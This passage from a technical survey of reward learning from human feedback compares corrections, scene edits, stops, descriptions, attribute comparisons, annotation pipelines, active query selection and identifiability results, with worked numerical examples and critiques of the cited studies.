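The two readings can lead to different conclusions from the same event. Suppose the delivery robot is about to pass too close to a glass door. Leaving it alone gives a return of 0, pushing it half a metre aside gives 2, and pushing it a full metre gives 1, because of the detour. With $\beta = 1$, a person chooses the half-metre push with probability 0.88 if the only alternative is doing nothing, and with probability 0.67 if the full metre is also an option. Under the second reading, the push is also evidence that half a metre is better than a metre. That is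 useful if the person chose the distance deliberately, but misleading if they just stopped pushing once the robot was clear of the glass.

Corrections are hard to collect for stored datasets. To improve a recorded segment, someone has to return to its first state and act from there, which may be possible in a simulator but isn't with a log of real driving. When the state can't be restored, Metz and colleagues suggest asking the expert for a better action at a single step. What would have followed that action is unknown, so there is no second segment to compare. Jeon and colleagues mention a version of their model for choices between actions, but it scores the actions by $Q^*$, so it again requires a value function.

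### Editing the scene

When a person pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table, takes a longer path and changes its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the push. Some preferences, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop, aren't about the robot's own movement. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) therefore let people correct the surroundings. A system replays the same robot motion while the person moves or changes virtual objects until the motion is acceptable, so the person can't be correcting the motion itself.

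Their method, FERRET, learns from traces, which are sequences of scenes that go from unacceptable to acceptable, such as a laptop sliding out from under the robot's arm. A network scores each scene from 0 to 1 by how strongly an unwanted feature is present, and a Bradley–Terry loss trains it to give lower scores to later scenes in the trace. In one version, the network's inputs describe each object relative to the robot's gripper. Moving the laptop left is then equivalent to moving the gripper right, so the network can learn from both scene edits and robot corrections.

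In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop, but only the laptop mattered. Every network gave high values to the area around both objects when the traces showed the robot moving away. When the traces instead showed the laptop moving away, the gripper-based version learned a map close to the true one, but two other versions, which also represent relations between objects, gave high values to too wide an area.

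The edit is still ambiguous. Moving the laptop away from the arm also moves it away from the cup, so "keep the laptop and the cup apart" would explain the edit just as well. The gripper-based version cannot represent that explanation, which may have helped it here but would hurt it if the explanation were true. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study. FERRET learns a feature rather than a complete reward. The robot also needs a weight for that feature to decide how long a detour is worth taking to avoid the laptop. Ngui and colleagues propose to estimate the weight in future work from edits that stop exactly where the motion becomes acceptable.

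### Stops

A stop ends the agent's run without showing what it should have done instead. Baur and colleagues assume that the person becomes more likely to intervene as mistakes build up. Each step has a loss $\Delta_t$, the lost return that Knox and colleagues add up as regret. The chance of stopping at step $\tau$, given that the run has lasted that long, is the hazard

$$h(\tau) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\tau - t}\, \Delta_t\Big)$$

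The number $\lambda$ sets how impatient the person is, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how long past mistakes continue to count. For three steps with losses of 0, 1 and 1, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$, the model gives:

| Step | Loss | Accumulated loss | Chance of stopping now, if still running | Overall chance of stopping at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
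| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

The hazard is higher at step three than at step two, but the run has only a 0.61 chance of reaching step three, and 0.61 × 0.63 = 0.38.

In the remaining cases, the segment ends before anyone stops it. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, because we can't tell from the recording whether a stop would have come later. Its likelihood is the chance of getting through every step without a stop, here $e^{-0.5} \times e^{-1} = 0.22$. Leaving these segments out of the training data would discard evidence that the behaviour was tolerable, and counting their last step as a stop would record an objection that nobody made. A segment with no losses has a likelihood of 1, so unstopped segments favour rewards under which the agent did well. A reward of zero everywhere fits them perfectly because it makes every loss zero, but it also makes the hazard zero, so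 a single observed stop rules it out.

Only the product of $\lambda$ and the losses matters, just as only the product of $\beta$ and the return difference matters in a comparison. To simulate stops, Baur and colleagues take the highest accumulated loss in each segment and choose $\lambda$ so that the hazard is 0.63 at the median of these values. Half the segments therefore reach a hazard of at least 0.63 at some point, whatever the quality of the dataset, so a simulated stop marks behaviour that is bad relative to that dataset.

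The simulation also uses $\rho = 0.1$, so the supervisor reacts mostly to the latest mistake and earlier ones hardly count. In the example, a faultless fourth step would have a hazard of 0.63 with $\rho = 1$ but only 0.05 with $\rho = 0.1$. The simulation leaves out the time real people take to react. A single stop at step three is most likely under a reward that puts the entire loss on that step, so a late reaction can lead the model to put the loss on a harmless action unless other feedback corrects it.

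Two other models of stopping start from different options. Jeon and colleagues compare letting the robot continue with having it stand still for the rest of the available time. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person knows the planned route and picks the best moment to end it, judging each moment by the return collected so far. Consider a faultless delivery robot that is five steps from the address, with a reward of −1 per step, $\beta = 1$ and eight steps available:

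- Under the hazard model, nobody ever stops it.
- In the model of Jeon and colleagues, standing still costs 8 and continuing costs 5, so a person stops it at the outset with probability 0.05.
- In the model of Ghosal and colleagues, every further step lowers the return so far. A person ends the run after one step with probability 0.64 and lets the robot finish with probability 0.01.

The last result looks absurd, but it would change if every step's reward were 2 higher. If people decide whether to stop based on the return so far, their stops therefore contain information about the absolute level of the rewards, which comparisons of equally long segments lack. The model suits a reward that is positive for useful steps and negative for harmful ones, but not one that penalizes time taken.

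### Descriptions

A description assigns value to features of behaviour rather than to a particular clip. Metz and colleagues define it as a score for a set of states and actions, as in "situations like these are worth this much". In a descriptive preference, the person says which of two such sets is better.

To simulate descriptions, they group all recorded state-action pairs by similarity into 10,000 clusters, which contain 50 pairs or fewer on average. They then average the states, actions and true rewards in each cluster, and train the reward model by regression to predict the average reward from the average state and action. Unlike a comparison of segments, a score for a single state and action identifies which step earned the reward. The scores are also in the units of the true reward, so they determine its level and scale.

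The program reads the reward straight from the simulator. A person could hardly supply labels like these, because they would have to score thousands of lists of average joint angles and speeds, and some of those averages may not correspond to a possible posture. The results with simulated descriptions are therefore weak evidence of how well descriptions from people would work.

People are more likely to describe what they want in words. Jeon and colleagues treat an instruction as a choice among the things a person could have said, and translate each into the set of all trajectories that comply with it. The person is more likely to choose an instruction whose trajectories have a higher average return. Suppose the person can say "take any route", "avoid the lobby" or "take route A", where routes A, B and C have their usual returns of 3, 2 and 0 and only C crosses the lobby. The average returns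 for the three instructions are 1.67, 2.5 and 3, and with $\beta = 1$ their probabilities are 0.14, 0.32 and 0.53. "Avoid the lobby" is therefore evidence that C is bad, but also that A is not much better than B, since otherwise the person would probably have asked for A. This inference, which linguists call pragmatic reasoning, depends on the list of alternatives. The robot must also first work out which trajectories comply with a sentence, which is a hard problem in itself.

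### Attributes and target strengths

Yuan and colleagues collect comparisons of separate attributes. For a simulated walking robot, annotators watch two clips and say which ranks higher on each of speed, stride length, left-leg preference, torso height and human-like movement. Higher isn't always better, since a normal gait lies in the middle of the leg-preference scale, between leading with the left leg and leading with the right.

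A first network learns a strength for each attribute from these answers, using a Bradley–Terry loss for each one. The strengths are then rescaled so that the weakest is 0 and the strongest 1. Next, someone specifies a target, which is a desired strength for every attribute, and a program compares clips by their distance from it:

$$d(\sigma, v) = \sqrt{\sum_i \big(\hat\zeta_i(\sigma) - v_i\big)^2}$$

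Here $\hat\zeta_i(\sigma)$ is the clip's strength on attribute $i$ and $v_i$ is the target. The clip with the smaller distance is preferred. These computed comparisons train a second network, the reward model $\hat r(s, a, v)$, which takes the target as an extra input.

For example, two clips might be compared on speed and torso height, with strengths of (0.9, 0.2) for the first clip and (0.5, 0.7) for the second. With a target of (1.0, 0.5), their distances from the target are 0.32 and 0.54, so the first clip ranks higher. With a target of (0.5, 1.0), the distances are 0.89 and 0.30, so the second ranks higher. One set of human answers can therefore train a family of rewards, and a user can ask for a different style of walking without collecting new labels.

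The annotators never say which clip is better overall, so the distance formula determines how the attributes trade off. It gives them equal weight, and a user who cares only about speed must still choose targets for the other four. The rescaling is also sensitive to extremes, so one exceptionally fast clip would push all the others towards the bottom of the speed scale and make the differences between them count for less. The computed labels contain no degrees of preference, so a clip that is slightly closer to the target gets the same label as one that is much closer. These assumptions would be easier to test if people also chose which clip was better overall for a given target in some cases.

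### Are keypoints and marked regions reward feedback?

Two more of the feedback types that Yuan and colleagues define involve pointing. For keypoint feedback, annotators mark important moments in a recording, such as picking up a key or turning a corner in a maze. A network learns to predict the nearest marked state from any state. (The printed loss has a minus sign before the distance between the predicted and marked states. Minimizing it would favor bad predictions, so the sign is presumably a misprint.) The policy then receives the predicted keypoint as an extra input that indicates the next subgoal.

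For visual feedback, an object detector draws boxes around the objects in a game image, and the annotator deselects those that don't matter. In one example, the annotator deselects the ladders and keeps the player, the key and the monsters. A network turns such labels into a saliency map, which scores each pixel's importance from 0 to 1. The policy receives the map along with the image.

Neither procedure trains a reward model. The marks change the information the policy has about a state, but the rewards it learns from must come from another source. If a feedback type is defined as input with a statistical link to the reward, keypoints and marked regions used this way don't count as one. Scene edits are harder to classify, since the feature they teach is meant to become part of a reward once it has a weight.

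A person could give reward feedback by pointing to part of a trajectory, if asked a suitable question. Jeon and colleagues sketch one they call credit assignment, in which a person looks at all the stretches of a given length in a trajectory and picks the one with the highest reward. On route B, where the step rewards are 1, 0 and 1, a person picking one step would choose the first or the last with probability 0.42 each and the middle one with probability 0.16, so such answers would locate the weak step.

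The existing keypoint labels can't simply replace these answers. Yuan and colleagues asked annotators for key movements and turns, and a turn may be important because agents often make mistakes there, not because it earns a high reward. A saliency map would be easier to reuse. If it were given to the reward model instead of the policy, it could discourage rewards that depend on irrelevant objects. When only the policy receives the annotations, a higher score shows that they helped it act, but isn't evidence of a better learned reward.

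## Collecting feedback from people

To label a stored dataset with human feedback, researchers must cut clips from it, show them to people and save the answers in a form a reward model can train on. The choice of clips, the wording of the instructions and the rules for discarding answers all affect the learned reward.

### From stored segment to label

Uni-RLHF, a platform by Yuan and colleagues, collects each label using four components. A query sampler picks two segments from the dataset, either at random or by a rule. The interface plays them as videos, for example of a one-legged hopping robot, next to a description of the task, and the annotator chooses left, right or equal. A translator converts the click into a standard code, so that "left" becomes the triple $(\sigma^0, \sigma^1, (1,0))$, and stores it in a database that many annotators can use at once. It encodes a rating as a segment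 with a whole number, and keypoints as a list of time steps. To add a dataset, a researcher writes three functions that load it, sample from it and draw its states.

Most clips last between two and four seconds at the frame rates Yuan and colleagues list. The right length depends on the task. Clips have 200 steps for the walking robots and ant mazes, 50 for the robot hand and driving tasks, and 40 for Atari games. Kharyal and colleagues chose 200 steps for their rating study because 50-step clips were too short to judge and much longer ones tend to make reward learning harder.

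In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) describe an interface designed more for studying the annotators. It offers a rating slider, a drag-and-drop ranking, a control for replacing one of the agent's actions or demonstrating from scratch, and a brush for marking important parts of an image. It stores each answer with a time stamp and a user ID, and can also record how uncertain the person was. The sampler can show increasingly skilled behaviour, or repeat clips to measure how consistently a person judges them. Metz, Lindner and colleagues also suggest splitting the rationality coefficient into parts for the feedback type, the task and the stage of training, though they concede that estimating every part separately is generally infeasible. They had not yet run a large user study when they published the design.

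### Paid workers and written criteria

Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 people to label clips. The workers were 18 to 45 years old, came from many professions and had no research experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. The datasets contain 2,000 queries for each of 29 tasks and 4,000 for the walking robot with five attributes, or 62,000 in all. Yuan and colleagues report a size of more than 15 million steps, which counts the recorded steps inside the clips, so one answer about two 200-step clips adds 400 steps. Playing every pair once, side by side, would take about 60 hours, or 36 minutes per worker, plus the time to decide.

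Workers received written rules for each task and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. For the Atari games, they also had to play for at least ten minutes. Under the rules, a robot that walks normally beats one that is about to fall or moves on one leg, even if the latter has travelled further. In the left-turn driving task, reaching the finish line comes first, then avoiding collisions and staying on the road, then average speed. Workers may call a tie if the speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second, a difference that would be hard to judge by eye in a three-second clip.

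To filter the answers, the researchers also mixed in clips that experts had already labelled and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on those clips. They checked answers during collection and rewrote task descriptions that workers had misunderstood.

To test these measures, experts labelled 300 segments of the left-turn task. Five crowdworkers then labelled 100 segments each in three settings: with only the task description, with the worked examples added, and with both the examples and the filter. Agreement with the experts rose at each stage and reached 98%. If the same five people went through the settings in that order, practice could explain part of the rise. Part of the filter's effect is also automatic, because it removes the labels of people who disagree with the experts.

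The 98% figure therefore shows that untrained people can apply the researchers' rules to this task, but not that they would choose the same way without the rules. Someone who fails the check may be careless, or may prefer a driver who waits at the junction to a faster one, and the filter excludes people for either reason. Filtering can therefore turn a mild majority preference into a strong one. Suppose 70 out of 100 people prefer the faster car. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a return gap of ln(70/30), or 0.85. If the filter removes most of the other 30 and agreement rises to 98%, the gap becomes 3.9.

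This filter often suits a benchmark, because researchers have a particular task in mind and careless answers would obscure it. But some of the resulting labels involve little human judgement. In three of the five Atari games, the written rule is that the clip with more points is better, so a worker who follows it is reading the game's score off the screen. The walking rules leave more room for judgement, such as deciding whether a gait looks normal. For a home robot meant to suit its owner, the same filter would remove the individual preferences the robot was supposed to learn.

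### Which pairs to ask about

When pairs of clips are chosen at random, people's answers often provide little new information. If one clip shows a robot walking and the other shows it lying on its back, even a poorly trained reward model can predict the answer. OPRL, by Shin and colleagues, therefore trains several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points and searches the recorded clips for pairs on which the models disagree. If a fraction $p$ of the models give the first clip the higher reward, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at an even split.

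Their alternative, information gain, also takes account of how confident each model is. Let $p_i$ be the probability that model $i$ assigns to the first clip winning, and $\bar p$ the average over $M$ models. Then

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits: 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certain outcome. Four models might make these predictions:

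| Pair | Predictions | Disagreement | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The models split evenly on pair 2, but they all rate its clips as nearly equal, so a person's answer would be only weak evidence for either half of the models. Ranking by disagreement still puts this pair above pair 3, while ranking by information gain puts it far below. Ranking by the entropy of the average prediction would put pair 4 level with pair 1, even though all four models rate the clips in pair 4 as close.

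Shin and colleagues compared the methods with scripted labels on five tasks where a useless reward scores badly. They started with a few random pairs, then added chosen ones in rounds. A score of 100 matches offline training on the true reward, and each figure is an average of three runs:

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
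| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Half-cheetah, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Disagreement did best on three tasks. Random choice beat it on the traffic task, although Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that disagreement beat random choice on all five. The kitchen result depends on how the scores are summarised. By the interquartile mean, which gives extreme runs less weight, disagreement led information gain by 138.5 to 102.8. The best method also depended on the policy algorithm. Estimating uncertainty by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, usually did worse than random choice here, but it did better than the group of models when CQL trained the policy.

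Yuan and colleagues ran a smaller test with human labels, collecting 100 new comparisons for each sampler. For disagreement sampling, they started with 20 random pairs and then twice chose 40 more. On the hopper-medium-replay dataset, policies trained with IQL scored an average over three seeds of 42.8 with random pairs, 63.3 with disagreement and 44.5 with entropy. Disagreement's lead is large compared with the standard deviations of 5 to 9 points, but those may only reflect variation between training runs on one set of labels per sampler. The hopper result is safer evidence than the paper's ant maze results, where two of the three scores and their standard deviations are identical to ones the paper lists elsewhere for other set-ups.

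Entropy did better in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which trained a four-legged robot by interaction. Choosing pairs by either entropy or disagreement beat random choice, but choosing them to cover the data evenly did not. The uncertain pairs also produced more ties, which matters for human labels because a person, unlike a perfect scripted teacher, may answer close questions less reliably than easy ones.

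Finding the pair that says most about the reward can still waste answers on behaviour that no good policy would show. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, therefore choose pairs by what they could reveal about the best policy. They train a value function for each reward model, which estimates future return, and pick the two trajectories that maximise

$$\big|\,(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)) - (V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2))\,\big|$$

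for two value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$. Suppose these give the delivery robot's corridor run values of 10 and 6, and its stairs run 4 and 9. One favours the corridor by 6 and the other favours the stairs by 3, so the pair scores 9. For two poor runs, circling the lobby (1 and 2) and standing still (2 and 1), the value functions also disagree about the winner, but the score is only 2. Disagreement would rate the pairs equally.

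The formula can also select a pair where both value functions give the same run a higher value, one by 20 and the other by 1. That pair scores 19, but a plain comparison shows only which run the person prefers, not by how much, so the answer might add little. The version that Yang and colleagues analyse mathematically avoids some wasted questions by considering only policies that could still be optimal.

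With ten queries per task and IQL for policy training, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, against 30.4 for OPRL and 57.0 for another method based on information gain. OPRIDE also changes the discount factor during policy training, so these averages don't isolate the effect of the questions. A separate test on seven tasks does, because it keeps the discount change fixed. The scores there average 58 for random pairs, 57 for disagreement and 83 for OPRIDE's pairs. Disagreement may need more labels before it becomes useful. Shin and colleagues found its advantage on half-cheetah smaller with 25 initial labels than with 50, and suggest that 25 were too few to train the models that have to disagree. (With 100, random pairs were already good enough.)

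People can also help choose which behaviours to compare. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested two interfaces with ten expert users. One was a standard pairwise interface, and the other let users explore and compare groups of behaviours, with suggestions from an algorithm. Each participant spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each interface, and the group interface led to the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 17% of the time.

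### Scripted teachers and real disagreement

Researchers often use scripted labels because a program can label thousands of pairs at no cost. The simplest scripted teacher always picks the segment with the higher return. Lee and colleagues define five less perfect ones by changing one property at a time:

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry probabilities with β = 1 |
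| Mistaken | Flips one answer in ten |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both returns are below a threshold |
| Tie-giving | Calls a tie if the returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight, with a factor of 0.9 per step |

In a 50-step clip, the myopic teacher puts about two thirds of the total weight on the last ten steps. The stochastic teacher makes more errors when two returns are close, whereas the mistaken teacher has the same error rate for every pair. For delivery routes A, B and C, with returns of 3, 2 and 0, the stochastic teacher errs on 27% of A–B comparisons and 5% of A–C comparisons, while the mistaken teacher errs on 10% of both. No set of returns fits the mistaken teacher's answers under the Bradley–Terry model, where a 90% preference implies a gap of 2.2. If A leads B by 2.2 and B leads C by 2.2, A should lead C by 4.4, but the teacher's 90% preference for A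 over C implies a gap of only 2.2.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, which trained policies through interaction with the environment, wrong answers often hurt performance badly. Ties and skipped questions did little harm, and on the four-legged robot they worked better than perfect labels. A likely reason is that a teacher who must always pick a winner gives the same label for a tiny difference as for a huge one.

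All these teachers start from the true return, so none represents a person who values something else. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that scripted labels often disagreed with a small set of expert human labels. A disagreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how close the two options in each pair were, since even a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 would contradict the script on 27% of A–B comparisons.

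Asking several people about the same pair gives better evidence. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the segment with the lower return never has more than an even chance of being preferred, whatever the value of β. A consistent majority for that segment therefore suggests that people are judging something other than the return. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which used five volunteers, describes comparisons where the segment with the higher return looked clumsy or indirect and most labellers preferred the other one. They did so even though the interface displayed the returns, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found makes people more likely to choose the segment with the higher number. But the paper doesn't report how common these comparisons were, and a majority among five people can arise by chance.

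### Asking for a particular demonstration

Choosing a good question can also mean choosing what a demonstration should be about. Someone guiding a robot arm with a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the problem by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

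$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much it matters to the person, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention the person paid to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the probability, so we can't tell from any number of similar demonstrations whether the person didn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it.

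The ASQ method looks for features whose values vary widely between demonstrations. It estimates how much variation to expect by simulating demonstrators who pay attention to a feature and others who ignore it, and it uses a language model to remove features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When fitting the reward, ASQ assumes that the new demonstrations reflect high attention to the named feature and low attention to the others. It assumes the opposite for the original demonstrations.

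Merker and colleagues tested the requests with twelve people and a real robot arm. Participants gave demonstrations without guidance, after watching the robot carry out its current policy, or after hearing the name of the doubtful feature. The researchers always supplied the correct feature, so the study didn't test whether ASQ can find it from people's demonstrations. Naming the feature improved the normalized reward by 0.021 on average. The reward fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when participants had watched the robot.

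Most of that advantage came from the attention weights, which the main comparison used only when the robot had named a feature. Without them, naming the feature gave a change of −0.017, similar to the changes in the other conditions. When every condition used the same weights, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. Merker and colleagues argue that the weights are justified only after a request, because otherwise the robot doesn't know what the person was attending to. Naming a feature does provide that information, but a robot could also get it by asking people afterwards what they had concentrated on.

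### Time and effort

Few studies measure what different kinds of feedback cost, and their times come from different tasks:

| Feedback | Time per answer | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Good-or-bad rating | 4.3 seconds | White and colleagues, clips of 1–2 seconds |
| Comparison | 6.9 seconds | White and colleagues, same clips |
| Demonstration | 15–17 seconds | Merker and colleagues, guiding a robot arm by hand |

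By these figures, one demonstration takes as long as two comparisons or four ratings. The demonstration times cover only the movement, not the additional time spent practicing with the robot. Ratings can also take longer than the table shows. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, a session lasted about an hour, including instructions and a workload survey, and yielded 159 ratings for one task or 115 for the other, which allows up to about half a minute per rating.

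Better questions don't necessarily make each answer easier to give. In the robot-arm study, Merker and colleagues found no significant difference in workload, which averaged 25.6 when the robot named a feature and about 28 otherwise. Five people preferred having the robot name a feature, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. Any saving in effort would have to come from needing fewer demonstrations, but everyone in the study gave the same number.

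The effort of giving feedback also depends on who starts the exchange. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the effort and information involved in binary ratings that a robot requests and those that people volunteer. Volunteered feedback avoids interrupting people, but their silence is ambiguous because they may be satisfied or may not be watching.

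## What each kind of feedback reveals

Each label rules out some reward functions and leaves others possible. The type of feedback limits which ones can be ruled out, even with unlimited labels. When labels are limited, the result also depends on how many there are, how accurate they are and how the reward model is trained.

### Reward ambiguity

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the ambiguity of a type of feedback. Let $R^*$ be the true reward and $f(R^*)$ all the feedback of that type that a person with that reward would eventually give. The ambiguity is the set of all rewards $R$ with $f(R) = f(R^*)$. These rewards would all produce the same feedback, so no learner can use it to tell them apart.

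Ambiguity about the reward doesn't matter for policy training if every reward in the set has the same best policy. Suppose, for example, that the delivery robot gets an extra 5 for entering a corridor and loses 5 for leaving it. Without discounting, the two cancel over any complete delivery, so the change can't be found by comparing complete deliveries, but it also doesn't alter the best policy. Changes of this kind are known as potential shaping.

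Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of feedback leave open in a single environment with unlimited data:

| Unlimited feedback | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of any segments | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping, and the rewards of steps no run can reach |
| Error-free comparisons of any segments | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |
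| Demonstrations with Boltzmann noise | Potential shaping, unreachable steps, and how a reward divides among an action's random outcomes |
| Perfect demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same best actions in the states the expert visits |

In the first row, comparisons can determine the absolute level of the rewards because the proof allows segments of any length, so a person could compare one step with no steps at all. The proof also assumes that $\beta$ is known. The earlier point that comparisons can't determine this level still holds for clips of equal length, which most studies use.

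Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones, because only disagreement among comparisons shows how large the difference in reward is between two options. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends on the noise having exactly the Bradley–Terry form, and that many other kinds of human error would not reveal the size of the difference.

Perfect demonstrations leave more uncertainty about the reward function than almost any other kind of feedback, but that uncertainty rarely matters for finding the best policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons can fail to identify the best policy when outcomes are random, as in Knox and colleagues' gamble.

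### What unlimited comparisons add

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare feedback types by the size of the set they leave. Machine teaching is the study of which examples a teacher who already knows the answer should give a learner. Their analysis assumes a linear reward $w^\top \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists features of a step and $w$ holds their unknown weights. It also assumes error-free feedback. Each answer then says that one trajectory is at least as good as another:

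$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)\big) \ge 0$$

Here $\Phi(\xi)$ is the discounted sum of the features along trajectory $\xi$. Each such constraint restricts the weights to one side of a hyperplane through the origin, and the reward ambiguity is the volume of the remaining region within a ball of radius 1.

For the three delivery routes, let $w_1$ be the weight on a step that brings the parcel closer and $w_2$ the weight on a step in the lobby. Without discounting, the feature totals are (3, 0) for route A, (2, 0) for B and (0, 3) for C.

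| Feedback | Constraints | Share of weights left |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | $w_1 \ge 0$ | 50% |
| Demonstration of A | $w_1 \ge 0$ and $w_2 \le w_1$ | 37.5% |
| A preferred to B, and B to C | $w_1 \ge 0$ and $w_2 \le \tfrac{2}{3} w_1$ | 34% |

Given three options A, B and C, a single demonstration of A reveals more than a single comparison because it ranks A above both B and C. But no number of demonstrations of A can rank B against C, while a second comparison, between B and C, can do so.

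Larian and colleagues prove the general version. Demonstrations relate an optimal trajectory to others with the same starting state. Corrections relate a better trajectory to a worse one, again from the same start. A stop relates a trajectory to a version of itself in which the robot stands still from some moment on. A person making comparisons could make every one of these judgements, and could also relate trajectories that start in different places or are both poor. Unlimited comparisons therefore leave a strictly smaller set than any of the other three, provided at least one comparison adds something the other type doesn't already imply. (The printed conditions for corrections and stops omit the requirement that the preferred trajectory really is better, which the proof needs.)

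If every run starts in the same state, unlimited corrections cover the same pairs as unlimited comparisons, so comparisons have no advantage. Segments from a stored dataset start in many different states, so comparisons could have an advantage there. But people may not judge by return when they compare segments with different starts. Someone who judges by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, may prefer a good recovery from a bad position to a mediocre segment from a good one, even when the recovery has the lower return. A learner that assumes people judge by return would then infer a wrong constraint on the reward from the comparisons that were supposed to help most.

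Corrections may also carry more information than this model captures. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses when a person steps in as well as the replacement behaviour, and builds extra preferences among the robot's actions leading up to the intervention.

The proof treats a demonstration as the trajectory with the highest return, which suits environments without randomness. When outcomes are random, an expert can make the right choice and still get a low return. In Knox and colleagues' gamble, an expert chooses between a certain 0 and an even chance of $r$ or −10. An expert who takes the gamble has shown that $r$ is at least 10, which can't be learned from comparisons of the outcomes, even unlimited error-free ones.

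No feedback type can reveal the weight of a feature that never varies. In a building without a kitchen, no comparison of routes shows how bad it is to cut through one. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to rule out rewards that feedback in a second environment would. They sampled 200 small grid layouts and found that the set of rewards not ruled out varied widely across them. A fixed dataset has the same kind of limit, because people can judge only the differences that appear among its recordings.

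### When labels are few

The order changes when there are few labels. On one small grid with two features, Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random queries of each type, repeated each draw 100 times and measured the share of weights not ruled out. Demonstrations ruled out the most at every budget, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. Even one demonstration reduced the set to a narrow wedge, because it contrasts the best action with every alternative in each state it passes through. Comparisons came close only at 15 to 20 queries. The paper describes them as overtaking demonstrations, but its curves show them only catching up, so the crossover is a theoretical result that the experiment does not show.

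Learning from corrections and stops soon levelled off, since new ones mostly repeated earlier constraints. Stops can still be more informative than comparisons when one danger dominates the task. In a second grid world, the reward weight was −8 for stepping on lava and −1 for distance from the goal. Randomly chosen stops led to a better learned reward than randomly chosen comparisons, because stops tended to come just before the lava and few random pairs of trajectories differed in lava contact. When an algorithm that knew the true reward chose the queries, however, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations all led to an average regret of 0 across the 50 layouts, while stops led to 0.188.

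Baur and colleagues tested the types of feedback with neural networks and policy training. The table gives their results for each type of feedback alone, as normalized scores averaged over ten runs, where a near-optimal policy scores 100. All the feedback is simulated.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 |
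| Grid with trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 |

Comparisons rank first on only one task and last on three. The paper describes the numbers of labels as identical across types, but it lists 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration for each grid. The demonstration beat the 64 comparisons on two of the three grids, which fits the finding of Larian and colleagues that demonstrations are efficient per query. It did far worse on the grid with a trap, perhaps because it gave no information about areas away from the expert's path.

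Each kind of feedback also led to its own faults in the learned reward. Comparisons covered the grid broadly but could give a high reward to places the agent often passed through on its way elsewhere. Ratings reliably identified the goal but revealed little about the area around it. Stops marked bad regions without showing where to go instead.

### Six types at ten thousand labels

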